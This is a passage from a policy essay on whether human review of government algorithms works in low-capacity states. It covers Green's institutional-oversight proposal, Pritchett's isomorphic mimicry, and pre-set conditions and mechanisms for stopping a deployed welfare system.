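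A decision to wait needs a review date. Without one, the vendor's pilot may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, or a useful system may sit unused for years.

### Whether a safeguard on paper is worse than none

Green argues that ineffective oversight makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame for its errors. If that is right, an empty safeguard can do more harm than none, because a legislature may permit a system it would have rejected had it known there was no reviewer.

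Green describes how Austria's public employment service used such a promise to defend an algorithm that informs decisions about what help job seekers get. The service had praised the algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but when critics raised its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Green also reports that Detroit's police chief admitted the force's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, yet the force disciplined the officers who had relied on it. Green argues that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, the agency should improve it, and stop using it if it can't.

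But people can also use a duty that exists only on paper to challenge the organisation that ignores it. Uber's drivers won in Amsterdam because European law gave them a right that a symbolic review did not satisfy. The judge in Buenos Aires ruled against the city because it had not set up the controls that its own law required. Both cases would have been much weaker without those laws.

The net effect of an empty safeguard therefore depends on whether it persuaded anyone to permit the system and whether anyone can enforce it. Green's objection is strongest in countries without working courts, where the safeguard can still reassure legislators but claimants can do little with it. An official can respond by keeping the safeguard in the law but giving it no weight in the decision to deploy until a test shows that it works.

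Some financial regulators have also become sceptical of relying on a reviewer. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board suggest that retaining overall accountability matters more. That would put the blame closer to where Green wants it, but it would not help if nobody could fine or dismiss the accountable executive.

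### When the alternative is a corrupt official or no service

Officials in Telangana defended their system by saying that the in-person checks it replaced had bred corruption. The general argument is serious, because people who write about AI's errors often compare it with a careful clerk, while a poor family may face a clerk who wants a bribe or an office that never opens. If nobody in a district can read an X-ray, refusing the software leaves patients without any screening.

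The argument is most convincing when a system adds a service. A screening programme that misses 10% of tuberculosis cases still finds 90% of them, in patients who previously had little chance of an early diagnosis. The argument is much weaker when a system takes away something people already have. A family that loses its ration card through a false match was better off under the old process, even if that process had faults.

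An agency that relies on this argument should also have to measure the old corruption. It could phone a random sample of past applicants and ask whether they paid a bribe and what happened if they refused. Without that measurement, the agency can make almost any system look good by comparing it with the agency's worst clerks. It should also check whether the bribes have moved, since an applicant who used to pay the clerk may now pay whoever edits the vehicle register.

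### Whether rules create the capacity they require

Supporters of strict oversight laws often reply that requiring oversight creates the capacity for it. They argue that no university will train AI auditors if no law requires audits, and that a finance ministry won't pay for reviewers it doesn't have to employ. Gujarat's experience provides some support for this view. Its 1996 rule on pollution audits led to bad audits for years, but it probably also helped create the audit firms that later did honest work under better rules.

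*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012), a paper on international development, describes two ways in which states keep failing while appearing to reform. In "isomorphic mimicry", an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one without doing the same work. If donors and ministers reward an agency for having the right laws and organisational charts, its managers gain little by trying something new that might work better but could visibly fail. In "premature load bearing", a new organisation is given tasks that are too hard for it and breaks down before it has learned to do simpler ones.

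Their clearest example is a modern courthouse in the Solomon Islands, which a foreign assistance mission paid for and which was used twice in its first year. Magistrates rarely visited, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. In India, researchers who visited rural schools in several states in 1996 found 48% of teachers absent. A national programme then paid for buildings, training and more teachers. Enrolment rose, but when researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48%.

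*Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019) compares, across many more countries, how long a construction permit should take by law with how long firms said it took. In states of middling capability (5 on a scale of 0 to 10), the share of firms that got a permit within 15 days fell by 8 percentage points with each extra 100 days of legal procedure, as one would expect from a stricter rule. In very weak states (1 on the scale), the share rose by 4 points. *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing* (Pritchett, 2019) gives the example of Sudan, where the law implied 270 days and the median firm reported five. A permit that arrives in five days probably reflects a private deal with an official rather than an efficient inspection.

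Kar and colleagues stress that these results describe a pattern and do not establish that strict rules caused the evasion. Their method also fits the data to a simple shape, and some of the country surveys covered barely 30 firms. But strict rules could plausibly lead to evasion in AI oversight. If a law requires five reviewers to fully review 200,000 cases, they can appear to comply only by signing files they haven't read. Once everyone in the office does this, a new reviewer who insists on reading each file will seem to be the problem.

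Waiting for oversight capacity before deploying is not a good answer either. Pritchett and colleagues used several ratings of state capability to estimate the fastest average pace at which each country could have improved since independence, then calculated how long it would take to reach Singapore's level at that pace. For the 15 weakest states, the average was 672 years. This is not a reliable forecast, since it extends a straight line from subjective scores, but it suggests that waiting until the regulator is ready could mean never deploying.

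A better approach is to require less and check that the agency complies. A law could start by requiring the agency to do 1,000 random rechecks a year and publish the result, then add duties once it has done this for two years. Campaigners may dislike such a modest law. Pritchett observes that people who have won a "beautiful" law tend not to want it relaxed, even when hardly anyone obeys it.

The law can also safely copy some safeguards from other countries. Pritchett and colleagues accept that a vaccine works anywhere, and that problems arise with services that need huge numbers of face-to-face judgments. A tamper-evident log is more like a vaccine, so a ministry can borrow the design from abroad. But hearing appeals, like teaching, depends on face-to-face judgments, so each country has to work out for itself who will listen to claimants, in what language and with what evidence.

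Funders could pay for results. Pritchett and colleagues discuss "cash on delivery" aid, in which a donor and a government agree on a target, the government chooses how to reach it, and the donor pays once a third party has verified progress. A development bank could pay a welfare ministry for each percentage point fall in wrongful refusals, as measured by an independent recheck. The ministry would then gain nothing from an oversight committee that never meets. The scheme would still need an honest third party, and the ministry might try to influence which cases that party rechecks.

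### Green's institutional oversight

Green's alternative moves the main check ahead of deployment. The agency first writes a justification that covers the red lines, the need for discretion and the algorithm's trustworthiness. If people are to oversee the system, the agency must also show that they can. Green suggests cheap online experiments with ordinary people to find the obvious problems, then laboratory tests with the officials who would use the system. The agency must also plan how to monitor officials' use of the system after launch, because that use can change over time, as it has among judges.

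The agency then publishes the report and can't use the system until the public or an elected body has approved it. Green's example for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology, discuss it at an open council meeting and win the council's vote. For state and national agencies, Green would adapt the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency announces a proposed rule, takes public comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts often check whether the agency has done this.

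This also relies on people who may be missing. Somebody outside the agency has to understand the report, the council has to be free to vote no, and somebody has to stop the agency from launching anyway. A legislature can neglect its role, as the Buenos Aires legislature did with its monitoring committee. A ministry could also hire a consultant to write an impressive justification and then hold a comment period that nobody hears about, which would be another case of mimicry.

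Even so, Green's proposal requires less of a weak state than human review does. A country needs one approval for each system instead of one reviewer's judgment for each case, so a small, capable team could cover many systems. If nobody approves a system, it stays off, whereas a system whose reviewer is missing usually keeps running. Keeping unapproved systems off is harmful where the alternative is no service at all, since a legislature that fails to act could keep tuberculosis software out of clinics for years. An exception for small pilots with a fixed end date would reduce this problem.

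A state with few experts could start with a simpler version. The agency would publish its comparison with the old process and the test results behind it, and a university or audit office would repeat part of the test. The office that pays the vendor would withhold the money until the agency's material and the results of the repeated test were both public. This version needs only two offices to do their jobs, though it would be much less democratic than what Green has in mind.

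### Stopping a system that is already running

An agency is unlikely to agree on what counts as failure after it has spent the money and announced the savings. It should therefore set the conditions for stopping before launch and publish them with the approval. For the benefit system in the example, they might be:

| Condition | Who could establish it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals exceed 6.1% of claims | An audit office or university that rechecks a random sample every quarter |
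| Any large group's error rate is more than twice the average | The same team |
| A quarter of the reviewers' posts are empty for a month | The payroll office |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors than the approval assumed | An outside tester |
| The vendor has changed the model and nobody has tested the new version | The body that holds the audit log |
| The agency has missed a deadline in a court order about the system | The court |

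The first condition should allow for chance. If the true rate is 5.5% and the team rechecks 1,000 claims each quarter, the measured rate will exceed 6.1% in about one quarter out of five. A first breach should therefore trigger a larger recheck within a few weeks, and the system should lose its power to refuse people if the recheck confirms the problem.

The agency must also be able to stop the system safely. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) concerns AI in financial markets, where switching off a trading system mainly halts new trades. But switching off a welfare system could halt everyone's payments. The agency should design the shutdown so that existing payments continue, the system issues no more refusals, and new claims go to the staff it kept from the old process. One district office could rehearse this for a day each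 year to check whether staff still know how to decide claims.

Finding somebody who will order the stop is harder. The AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system relies on the organisation that chose the system to admit its mistake. A finance ministry can stop paying the vendor, but it may not want to if wrongful refusals save it money. A court can order a stop, as one did in Buenos Aires, but only after somebody has sued.

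An audit office could act faster if the software needed its permission to continue refusing claims. Each quarter the office would enter a code after publishing its recheck, and without the code the system could approve claims but not refuse them. The agency's programmers might be able to bypass this, so the payment office should also reject any refusal issued without a valid code. If the audit office is understaffed and misses a quarterly recheck, the public pays for some ineligible claims until the office catches up.

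In some countries, an assessor will find nobody outside the agency who has both the power to stop a system and a reason to use that power. In those countries, the agency should not let a system refuse or cancel claims, or accuse claimants. It could still use one to approve claims early, as long as the existing clerks keep deciding the rest.
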